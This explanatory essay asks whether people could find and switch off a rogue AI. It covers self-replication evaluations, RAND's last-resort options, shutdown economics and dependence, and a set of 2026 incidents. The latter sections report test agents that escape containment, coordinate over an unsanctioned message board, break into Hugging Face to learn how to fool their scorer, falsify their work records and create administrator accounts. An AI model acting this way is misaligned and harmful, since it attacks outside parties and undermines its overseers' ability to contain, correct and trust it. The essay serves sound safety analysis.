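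Bitcoin, a digital currency, has run since January 2009 because thousands of computers around the world keep a full copy of its record of payments. The record now takes up hundreds of gigabytes, not far short of the size of a very large AI model's weights, so size alone does not stop people from keeping copies of something they value. When China banned Bitcoin mining (the computing work that keeps the record secure) in 2021, the network lost about half its computing power within a few months. It had recovered by around the end of the year, largely because miners had moved their machines to other countries.

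Published weights resemble Bitcoin in that people in many countries want to keep and use them. A model that copied itself would start without such supporters, though it might gain some by paying people or doing useful work. It would be more robust than Bitcoin in one way, because each copy can work alone, while Bitcoin's computers have to agree on a single record.

Neither case shows what would happen in a real emergency. The worm's makers did relatively little with it, and most governments have chosen to tolerate Bitcoin. If a model were killing people, governments would search much harder than they did for Conficker, and cloud companies would probably accept inspections they would now refuse.

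### Whether models can copy themselves yet

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published results in April 2025 on the separate abilities a model would need to copy itself and keep the copies running. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. That number fell to 9 when the institute counted only the hardest version of each. The model did badly at passing cloud companies' identity checks and at setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that models at the time posed no credible threat of self-replication.

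In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on these tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent, though it still thought models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The models tested are now more than a year old, so the figure probably understates what the best systems can do. But passing most of the tests separately is limited evidence that a system would succeed in real conditions, where it has to do everything in one attempt while people try to stop it. If it had a 60 per cent chance at each of five independent stages, it would get through all of them about 8 per cent of the time. A system that could keep trying would have better odds, unless its failures alerted someone.

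In 2024, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, considered what might limit a population of rogue AI agents that earned money and bought computing power. It found no decisive barrier to their reaching a large scale. Because this was a written analysis of systems more capable than those that existed, it shows that the scenario is coherent but is little evidence of how likely it is. The important uncertainty is whether such a system could replace computers faster than people found them.

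### Amodei's warning about the internet

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable and just as badly aligned. He worried that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers that someone controls remotely. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars and would grow if AI became more powerful without adequate safeguards.

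Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reported a mixed response from security specialists. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and expensive, because it is many separate networks using different technologies. She also asked what "take over" would mean. Greg Notch of Expel called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that people who make such predictions don't show the steps that would lead there. Amodei's essay does leave out most of those steps. Sabin adds that the agents at OpenAI were taking part in a hacking test with their safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests) switched off.

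Others described a real but smaller danger. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars of damage by compromising only a few widely used software suppliers. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 had similar reach without any attacker. Jack Nelson of Ivanti said that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption.

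The objection most relevant to shutdown came from Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. He pointed out that a swarm of AI agents needs models and the hardware to run them, which he called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs its owner little because the victims supply the computers. The provider of a commercial model can monitor a swarm that uses it and cut it off, and if the swarm uses an open model instead, somebody has to pay for the computing.

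The need to pay for computing power may not limit a swarm much. At an illustrative rental price of $2.50 an hour per accelerator, the 16 accelerators in the Mistral example would cost about $350,000 a year. A successful criminal group could afford that, and one copy of the weights can run many agents at once. A swarm might also steal computing power, and would then lose it only if the theft were discovered.

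Lee's point also concerns the models, not the hijacked computers. Amodei's botnet would not need a large model on every device, because each device could run a small program like Conficker while models in a few data centres controlled it. People who found those data centres could stop the swarm but would still have to clean up the devices. The devices would be much less dangerous without the models, however, and engineers have dealt with abandoned botnets before.

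Two researchers quoted by Gulf News dispute how much the Hugging Face attack proves. Vishal Misra of Columbia University says the agents did what their training had rewarded and the test's security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the attack an example of negligence rather than of a super-capable AI going rogue. Both may be right about the cause, but a swarm that escaped through negligence would be just as hard to find.

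Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, argues that predictions of cyber catastrophe have followed the same pattern for thirty years and failed, and that journalists treat serious people's worry as evidence of the threat. This history is a good reason to doubt predictions of a catastrophe within six to twelve months. Sulmeyer (2026), in *How Will AI Affect Cyber Operations?*, agrees that cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects. He gives three reasons for this: attackers could not confidently predict the effects of their operations, secrecy hindered them, and they never had enough experts. He thinks AI will mainly relieve the shortage of experts, which has been the most important limit. If he is right, thirty years of failed predictions are weaker evidence about the next ten years, though the other two limits would remain.

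### RAND's last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines what the United States could do if a rogue AI, meaning a system responsible for a loss of control, had already spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. The paper focuses on what the country could do quickly, on its own and with global reach, and considers a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI tools.

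A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces a pulse that can induce damaging voltages in electronics. Vermeer concludes that this could work only under four assumptions:

- The pulse would do enough damage to the equipment the AI system needed.
- The United States would have enough suitable weapons and could deliver them.
- The attack would hurt the AI system more than it hurt humanity's ability to fight back.
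- Other nuclear powers would not mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

The first is impossible to check without setting off a weapon, and buildings provide a lot of protection. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. The pulse might do more harm to the power grid. A single explosion produces a field above 75 per cent of the maximum over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would also have to be spaced out in time, because the atmosphere needs to recover after each one. If people knew which data centres to target, he points out, it would be better to cut off their power.

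Shutting down the internet is meant to stop the AI system from spreading further and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three approaches:

| Approach | What it would require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the largest networks from directing traffic | Control of nearly all of them at once, though most are probably outside the United States | A capable system might set up other routes |
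| Shut down the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses | Control of 12 operators, 9 of them based in the United States | Stored copies would work for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites, with almost every country's agreement | Satellites and private connections would remain |

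Shutting down only part of the internet might be more practical. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI system. People would then have to remove it without using the internet to organise the work, and they would also lose many essential services.

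The specialised tools come in two forms. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue AI and delete it, and could have whole data centres at its disposal while the rogue AI had to scavenge for computing power. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but nobody has built them, and a hunter with enough freedom to defeat the rogue AI might itself be hard to control. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, similarly hopes that well-built AI systems will be among the best defences against badly built ones. Vermeer would let designers leave the kill switch out of digital vermin if necessary, because the rogue AI might find and use it. People could then end the emergency but be left with a second program they were unable to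 stop.

He concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against a rogue AI that has spread globally, but that planning and coordination before a crisis could make better options available. He also concludes that preventing such a crisis is essential, since there may be no remedy.

The first conclusion covers only some ways of stopping a system, because Vermeer deliberately left out local measures and anything that required long negotiations with other countries. His paper is strong evidence against relying on one dramatic act by one government, but much weaker evidence about whether cloud companies in 30 countries could find and stop the same system if they had rehearsed. The hardware example matters here because the companies would have a limited number of places to search if the system could run only in data centres. If it could run on a gaming computer, their situation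 would be much closer to the one Vermeer assumed.

### Finding out who is responsible

People can't switch off a rogue AI until they realise they are dealing with one. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise they ran four times with current and former officials and policy analysts, who played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world.

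The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to move forces quickly to forestall it elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had attacked, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so wrongly blaming China in the first week might have lost them its help in the second. Smith and colleagues therefore consider rapid attribution one of the most important things to prepare. Players also looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

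The participants doubted that the government could shut down particular systems. They did not know which vulnerable machines were in use or which to disconnect first, and they thought any shutdown would need help from the companies that made and ran them, some of which were abroad. Some participants wanted physical switches built into the machines in case the software was compromised. Four games cannot show how a real government would behave, and the organisers had decided in advance that the agents would spread. But attacks would be hard to attribute regardless of that decision, since an attack by rogue agents could look much like an attack by people using agents.

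### What would settle the question

Researchers could usefully measure the smallest hardware that can run a model able to sustain itself by getting its own computing power and replacing copies as people remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that outsiders control something the system needs if such a model always requires a data centre, but they would need a different argument if one graphics card is enough. Researchers would have to repeat the measurement often, because small models keep improving.

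A search exercise would test how well people could find and stop copies of a system running in many places. A developer could place copies of a harmless, marked model on rented machines at several cloud companies in different countries, without telling the search teams where. The teams would try to stop every copy, and the organisers would record how long it took and how many the teams missed. Chips that could receive a stop signal would make this easier, if manufacturers built them. A search that took weeks would be alarming, because a real system would be trying to hide and spread in the meantime. Success within hours would be more encouraging, but would show only that the teams could find a model that stayed where someone had put it.

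## Would people be willing to switch off a system they depend on?

An off switch is useful only if somebody is willing to use it. People who think advanced AI is a different kind of hazard worry that a system could become too useful to stop, and that it might do so deliberately. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly enough to keep other ways of doing the work. Accident researchers would be the least surprised if people were reluctant to switch a system off, since many of the disasters they study began with somebody who did not want to interrupt production.

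*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay that grew out of a meeting at the British Foreign Office, compares AI systems that people depend on to banks that are "too big to fail". A government can close a large bank, but the closure would ruin innocent people, who would fight it. According to the essay, this kind of dependence is likely to hinder the shutdown of AI sooner than resistance by the systems themselves.

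### Why a working switch might go unused

Suppose that stopping a system costs *C*, that the disaster people fear would cost *H*, and that the chance of the disaster is *p*. If stopping would certainly prevent it, a stop is worthwhile when

*p* > *C*/*H*

As more services come to rely on a system, a sensible person would be much less ready to switch it off, even if the switch still works and the danger is the same. If a stop costs £10 million and the disaster would cost £1 billion, stopping is worthwhile once people think the chance of disaster is above 1 per cent. If greater reliance raises the cost of a stop to £500 million, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent.

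How disruptive it is to switch off a system depends partly on whether people can still do the work themselves. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the fall. If the doctors lost some skill, switching off the AI would leave patients worse off than if the centres had never introduced it.

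The company that decides may also bear the full cost of a shutdown but only part of the cost of a disaster. If it would bear all of a £10 million shutdown but only a tenth of a £1 billion disaster, it has a financial reason to wait until the chance of disaster reaches 10 per cent. Competition adds to the pressure to wait, because customers who leave during a shutdown may not come back.

No one will know *p* with much confidence either. A monitor might detect 99 per cent of real emergencies and give a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary days. If a real emergency comes on one day in 10,000, only about one alarm in 100 would be real. Those odds would barely justify a £10 million stop and would fall far short of justifying a £500 million one. Staff would also get used to ignoring the alarm, as the Therac-25's operator did with the machine's harmless stops. In principle, *H* is so large for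 civilisational-scale harm that even a very slight suspicion would justify a stop. But anyone could then demand any stop by describing a bad enough disaster, and people are right to be wary of that.

Waiting for better evidence therefore often seems reasonable until it is too late. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* gives the example of NASA's Artemis I rocket, which managers left on the launch pad in 2022 as a storm approached because moving it would have delayed the launch. By the time the forecast was clearly bad, they could no longer move it. (The rocket survived and flew the following week, which can't have discouraged anyone from taking the same gamble again.)

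It may also be unclear who has to act. The same essay points out that OpenAI and Microsoft both ran GPT-4 on their own services, so an engineer at one company could not have stopped it alone. Even a simple shutdown may not last. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline 16 hours after release in 2016, then accidentally put it back online a week later during testing.

The essay's main example is Sam Altman, whom OpenAI's board dismissed as chief executive in November 2023. Within five days, under pressure from staff and investors, the board agreed to take him back. Senior employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and his departure threatened the sale. In a comment on the essay, a reader objects that people turned against the board only when it failed to give a good reason, so switching off an AI system would work if there were a good reason to do it.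 The objection is fair, but the early signs of an AI emergency might be just as hard to explain to people who stood to lose money.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update on 19 July 2024. Microsoft estimated that it disabled 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. The effects were out of proportion to that figure because many airlines, banks and hospitals had installed the same CrowdStrike component throughout their operations. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Tully and colleagues (2025) found signs of disruption at 759 of the roughly 2,200 American hospitals whose networks they could observe. The affected services included patient records and patient monitoring.

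CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but a computer that kept crashing could not reliably download the correction. Technicians had to restart many of the machines by hand and delete one file from each. The company reported that about 97 per cent of all the affected machines were working again by 25 July. At the hospitals, more than half of the affected services had returned within six hours.

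This accidental outage gives a rough idea of the disruption that suddenly stopping one shared component would cause. It was milder than an AI shutdown would be in one respect, because the technicians were restoring software that everyone wanted back. People who had switched off a dangerous AI system would have to keep it off and find something else to do its work. The outage also shows that preparation matters. Most of Delta's rivals were flying normally within a day or two, and many hospitals had paper procedures to fall back on.

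### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after a government order, and did so much faster than most people would have expected. Willison (2026) had his computer greet the model about once a minute, and he logged the last reply shortly before 9:59 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. So he, at least, lost access less than five hours after the order reached Anthropic. The model came back on 1 July, about 18 days later.

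The government used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first major use of these controls directly against AI models rather than chips. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not apply the order to foreigners alone. A shutdown can reach well beyond what an order requires if the provider cannot block only the users it covers.

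The two sides disagreed about whether there was an emergency. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic tested several less capable models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they could find the same flaws. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow weakness should not lead to the recall of a model available to hundreds of millions of people. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. One department was therefore able to stop the service without first convincing Anthropic that there was an emergency.

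The suspension halted a ServeTheHome writer's programming project because Anthropic's older models were much less accurate at it. Critics complained that the suspension gave Chinese developers time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added a safeguard and agreed to work with officials on future releases. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) describes this arrangement as a fragile truce.

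But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Hardly anyone could have built a business around it by then, and the error message in Willison's log gave the name of an older model to use instead. The episode shows that a government can have a commercial model withdrawn within hours, but it is weak evidence that the same could be done with a model people have relied on for years.

### The Pentagon's slow removal of Claude

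The American military is a better test of that. Claude was the first AI model to run on its classified networks, where staff used it to analyse intelligence and help identify possible targets. Then Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology at once, but gave the military six months to do so, as Fortune (2026) reported. The United States attacked Iran the next day, and the military went on using Claude in the war.

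The difficulty in replacing Claude at the Pentagon lay in everything people had built around it. A source close to Palantir, whose Maven platform included Claude, called replacing the model itself simple in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. But staff had written prompts and automated routines for Claude, and one contractor told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. According to the Reuters report, published by Air Force Times (2026), people were also "slow-rolling" the change. Some were still using Claude to build new routines, and the information chief at one agency was betting that the dispute would end before the deadline. Others had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel.

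The Pentagon said in October that it had stopped using Claude, more than a month after its deadline. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, had told reporters in September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved off Claude and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the BBC's sources said that the department was still using Claude a week before the October announcement, and that Claude was embedded in Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). If they are right, Michael was mistaken about where his department was running a model he had orders to remove.

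So an organisation whose members are used to obeying orders took seven months to stop using one supplier's product. It would probably have moved faster in an emergency, because this order arose from a dispute over contract terms, nobody claimed that Claude was about to hurt its users, and many staff thought the decision foolish and likely to be reversed. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, and that Maven's users preferred a newer OpenAI model. Switching faster would also have carried a risk. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that people might keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

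### The protest over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users complained that the new model was colder or worse at the work they used it for, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. The users had no formal power over the company, but they could cancel their subscriptions.

That April, OpenAI had undone an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily. Some of what users missed may therefore have been close to the behavior that worried the model's critics. *Can't we just unplug it?* predicts that emotional dependence will create pressure against unplugging AI systems, perhaps as much as economic dependence will, and warns against letting people see these systems as friends or partners.

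However, OpenAI did remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after two weeks' notice. By then most users had moved to newer models, and OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent still chose GPT-4o each day. That could be hundreds of thousands of people, and some protested again, but this time the company did not give in. Users' attachment seems to have been strong enough to make OpenAI reverse its earlier, abrupt withdrawal, which was made for convenience. Nobody has yet tested whether it would do the same when a model is withdrawn for safety, and the company has a much better reason to hold firm.

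### Losing control without a rogue AI

In all these cases somebody could still have decided to stop the system. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describes how a society might lose that ability. The paper distinguishes decisive catastrophes, which are sudden events such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from accumulative ones, which build up from individually survivable harms, including manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and insecure software. Together these harms weaken institutions and people's trust in them until the society collapses under a shock it would once have absorbed, perhaps a large cyberattack. An emergency stop is of little use against this process because no single system looks dangerous enough to stop before the collapse.

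*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any sudden shock, even if every AI system obeyed its owner. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. Workers can strike, taxpayers can withhold money and soldiers can refuse to fire. If AI does the work more cheaply, employers and government departments have a good reason to replace people, and as they come to need people less, they have less reason to consider them. Companies that no longer depend on human workers can still lobby for laws that suit them, while AI systems produce more of the news and culture that shape what people want. People who wanted to give up the technology would then have little left to bargain with.

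One objection is that people who are no longer needed as workers can still own things and vote. Pensioners do both, and governments give them a lot of attention. But pensions depend on laws that somebody has to keep enforcing, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day.

Critics also ask why obedient AI systems would not warn their owners and help them organise. They probably could, but a warning doesn't solve the problem if any company that acted alone would be ruined. Governments sometimes solve such problems with rules that bind every company at once, and if adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, governments would have decades to do so.

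History is somewhat reassuring, because machines replaced most farm workers in rich countries during a period when ordinary people gained political power. But those workers found other jobs in which employers needed them. The argument for gradual disempowerment depends heavily on AI leaving too few such jobs, and employment figures so far don't establish that. Both accounts are also hard to test because neither gives a threshold. Some loss of trust or influence happens in every decade, and societies often repair the damage.

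### Lead, CFCs and fossil fuels

People have given up technologies they relied on, but rarely quickly. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and by the following year workers who made the lead additive were dying of lead poisoning. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s. By then carmakers needed unleaded petrol anyway, because lead ruins the catalytic converters they were starting to fit to reduce other pollution. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel because their engines were designed for it.

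CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were phased out much faster. Chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer, researchers reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. By 2010 almost all production had ended. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and governments soon added a fund to help poorer countries switch. The treaty also allowed exceptions, such as for asthma inhalers, where a sudden stop would have hurt people.

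When governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous climate change, no substitute for fossil fuels was as cheap and complete, and fossil fuels still supply roughly four-fifths of the world's energy. Millions of businesses produce or burn them, and a country that cuts back alone pays the cost while others share the benefit.

The difference was mainly whether users could get nearly the same service in another way, and whether the producers were few enough to regulate or stood to gain from the change. The amount of harm people expected mattered less, since climate change is at least as serious as lead poisoning. Withdrawing one AI model looks more like withdrawing CFCs, because a handful of companies make the leading models and a customer can switch to another, though switching helps only if the other model does not have the same fault. Giving up advanced AI as a whole would be more like giving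 up fossil fuels, and open-weight models add many more suppliers.

Japan's nuclear shutdown shows that people will accept an expensive substitute for a system they depend on if they are frightened enough. Nuclear reactors produced more than a quarter of the country's electricity before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, and by May 2012 none was running. Japan burned more gas and oil in its existing power stations and used less electricity. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) estimated that the resulting rise in electricity prices caused more deaths than the accident, mostly by discouraging people from heating their homes. Dependence on the reactors made the shutdown deadly but did not prevent it, though the decision came only after an accident that everybody could see.

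### What would settle the question

Organisations could measure their dependence on an AI system by switching it off for a day without warning staff. Google did something similar with Chubby, an internal service so reliable that other teams had stopped preparing for its failure. Its engineers began taking Chubby down on purpose to expose programs that could not work without it. A hospital or bank that ran such a test every year would learn how long its staff took to resume the work and how well they did it. Steady or falling recovery times would support Narayanan and Kapoor. If recovery took longer each year, that would be evidence, currently lacking, that people are becoming unable to stop these systems.

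The best evidence that managers would act on an uncertain alarm would be a company that stopped a profitable, widely used system because of an ambiguous warning, then kept it off while customers complained and rivals gained ground. A planned test cannot provide that evidence. Assessing gradual disempowerment would require evidence over a much longer period on whether governments that rely less on their citizens' work and taxes also become less responsive to them.

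## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about warning and correction

Flying became safe largely because small failures came before large ones, people noticed them, and airlines and regulators corrected the causes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. People who think advanced AI is a different kind of hazard doubt this, because a system that planned ahead might hide its faults until it was too late to correct them. Accident researchers expect plenty of warnings but think organisations will explain many of them away.

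Even in aviation, a warning can fail to reach the people who need it. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA. On 1 December, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots from every airline.

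### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant the agents to work alone in isolated environments. To see the models' full abilities, it had switched off some of the safeguards that its commercial products use. OpenAI explained in a technical report on 26 August how these agents came to attack another company.

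The trouble began in training two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent needed a file it could not get, so it left a note asking other agents to supply it. Others found such notes and added their own, and soon they had a message board that nobody at OpenAI had intended. By 26 May, some agents were reaching the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both the board and the internet access around that time.

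On 27 June a security monitor raised an alarm about agents probing OpenAI's internal network. The staff on call correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym, a hacking test, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents in such a test are supposed to look for weaknesses, but these agents should not have been looking for them in OpenAI's internal network.

A week later the agents put so much load on a shared internal service that it crashed. Staff who investigated found that agents had taken control of it. They took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and resumed the security tests on 7 July. But the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. OpenAI had repaired the service without dealing with the agents' behaviour, and by the end of 8 July the agents were back on the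 internet and had a new message board.

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examine what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them used the new board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

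The attack began on 11 July. According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one server to controlling several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, with the help of its own AI tools. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to an autonomous system of AI agents and reported no sign of tampering with the company's public models. The next day OpenAI, which did not yet know that the agents were its own, asked Hugging Face as a customer whether its data was affected.

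OpenAI found out on 20 July. An alarm the day before had led its staff to some Hugging Face login details. When the staff asked Hugging Face to cancel these, they learned that it already had. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the affair.

By then the attack had been over for a week, and OpenAI had not stopped it. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which dates the last action to 13 July. Many of the agents' runs had ended the day before, at around the time Hugging Face was responding to the intrusion, but Wijk and colleagues could not determine why they ended.

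Agents inside OpenAI's own systems carried on for longer. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the shared service, so the earlier runs still had effects after they ended. The next day staff blocked ExploitGym and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July OpenAI thought it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible. It later found another version in use on its own computers, where finding every copy ought to be easiest, and shut it down on 29 July.

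Sixty-nine days passed between the first note on the board and the discovery that one company's agents had attacked another company. Fourteen days before the attack, the staff on call had decided not to stop the run.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, a very persistent model and messages between agents. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and agents given those 198 were the most likely to look for another way to pass. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

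The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype, which OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and work with other agents. Its training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and was rewarded. OpenAI found afterwards that such behaviour had become more common as training went on. The company had therefore unknowingly been part of the way to training its models to do what they later did to Hugging Face.

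Greenblatt writes that within four hours the agents had found a way to work out the correct answer to any task in the test, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got it. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, most of them looking for information about the scorer so that they could fool it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up a check on how the agents got their answers.

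Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of their own work records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. The agents did this to mislead the scorer, and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

Some agents ended their own runs to give the others information about the scorer. This is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation. It also means a group of agents can keep pursuing a goal even when individual members are not trying to keep running, so stopping a few of them may achieve very little.

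### A bad test environment or a warning about AI

Security specialists can fairly describe this as an ordinary failure by a company that should have known better. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, as Fortune (2026) reported. People ended the incident by ordinary means, such as cancelling passwords, blocking a test and rebuilding servers.

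OpenAI's later experiments also support this reading. When OpenAI gave the models the instructions and software that its customers get, their tendency to break into infrastructure during the test fell more than a hundredfold. If the same factor applied to joining the attack, about 7 agents would have taken part instead of 700. The difference might be even larger, because 7 agents might never have found one another. But a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once cannot ignore a problem that affects only a few of them. The results are also preliminary and come from the company whose safeguards were in question.

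The incident can be read in a more worrying way, because nobody had asked the agents to deceive a scorer, organise themselves or attack anyone. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI itself concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The agents made little effort to hide from staff. They left their messages on OpenAI's systems, crashed a service and set off alarms, yet the company took ten weeks to understand what was going on. It would presumably have taken longer if the agents had been hiding.

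Both readings can be true. Poor isolation explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them carried on after recognising that they were no longer working on their task. A better-built environment would have protected Hugging Face without changing what the agents were inclined to do. Whether that inclination matters depends on whether companies can keep building environments that contain more capable models, and on whether better training can remove the inclination.

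The incident does not support the claim that a dangerous system would give no warning, since there were several warnings before this one hurt anyone outside the company. But those warnings did not lead to the quick redesign that Narayanan and Kapoor expected. The accident researchers' account fits the incident best. In May, June and early July, someone at OpenAI saw part of the problem and either had an acceptable explanation for it or fixed only that part.

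### Other incidents, and what followed

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have said that their systems hacked into places they should not have (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives details of Anthropic's case, and Anthropic described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The table compares the main incidents by how long they took to come to light.

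| Developer and date | What the agents did | When it came to light | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests; a malicious program that one model published ran on 15 systems | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Anthropic halted outside security tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks |
| OpenAI, 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | OpenAI blocked the test, then stopped using the model |
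| OpenAI, 20 September | An agent escaped during a training run | OpenAI had disclosed it by 25 September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most advanced models |

Anthropic's agents were outside containment for up to three months before the public learned of it. The Anthropic and OpenAI incidents both began in security tests that did not contain the models as intended, which suggests a weakness in how the industry runs these tests and not just in one company's staff.

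OpenAI first paused training in the summer. In August, Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, which relays a Reuters investigation, reported that OpenAI also moved about a quarter of the engineers who run its production systems to security work. Reuters' sources said staff had been warning the company's leaders about weak security for years.

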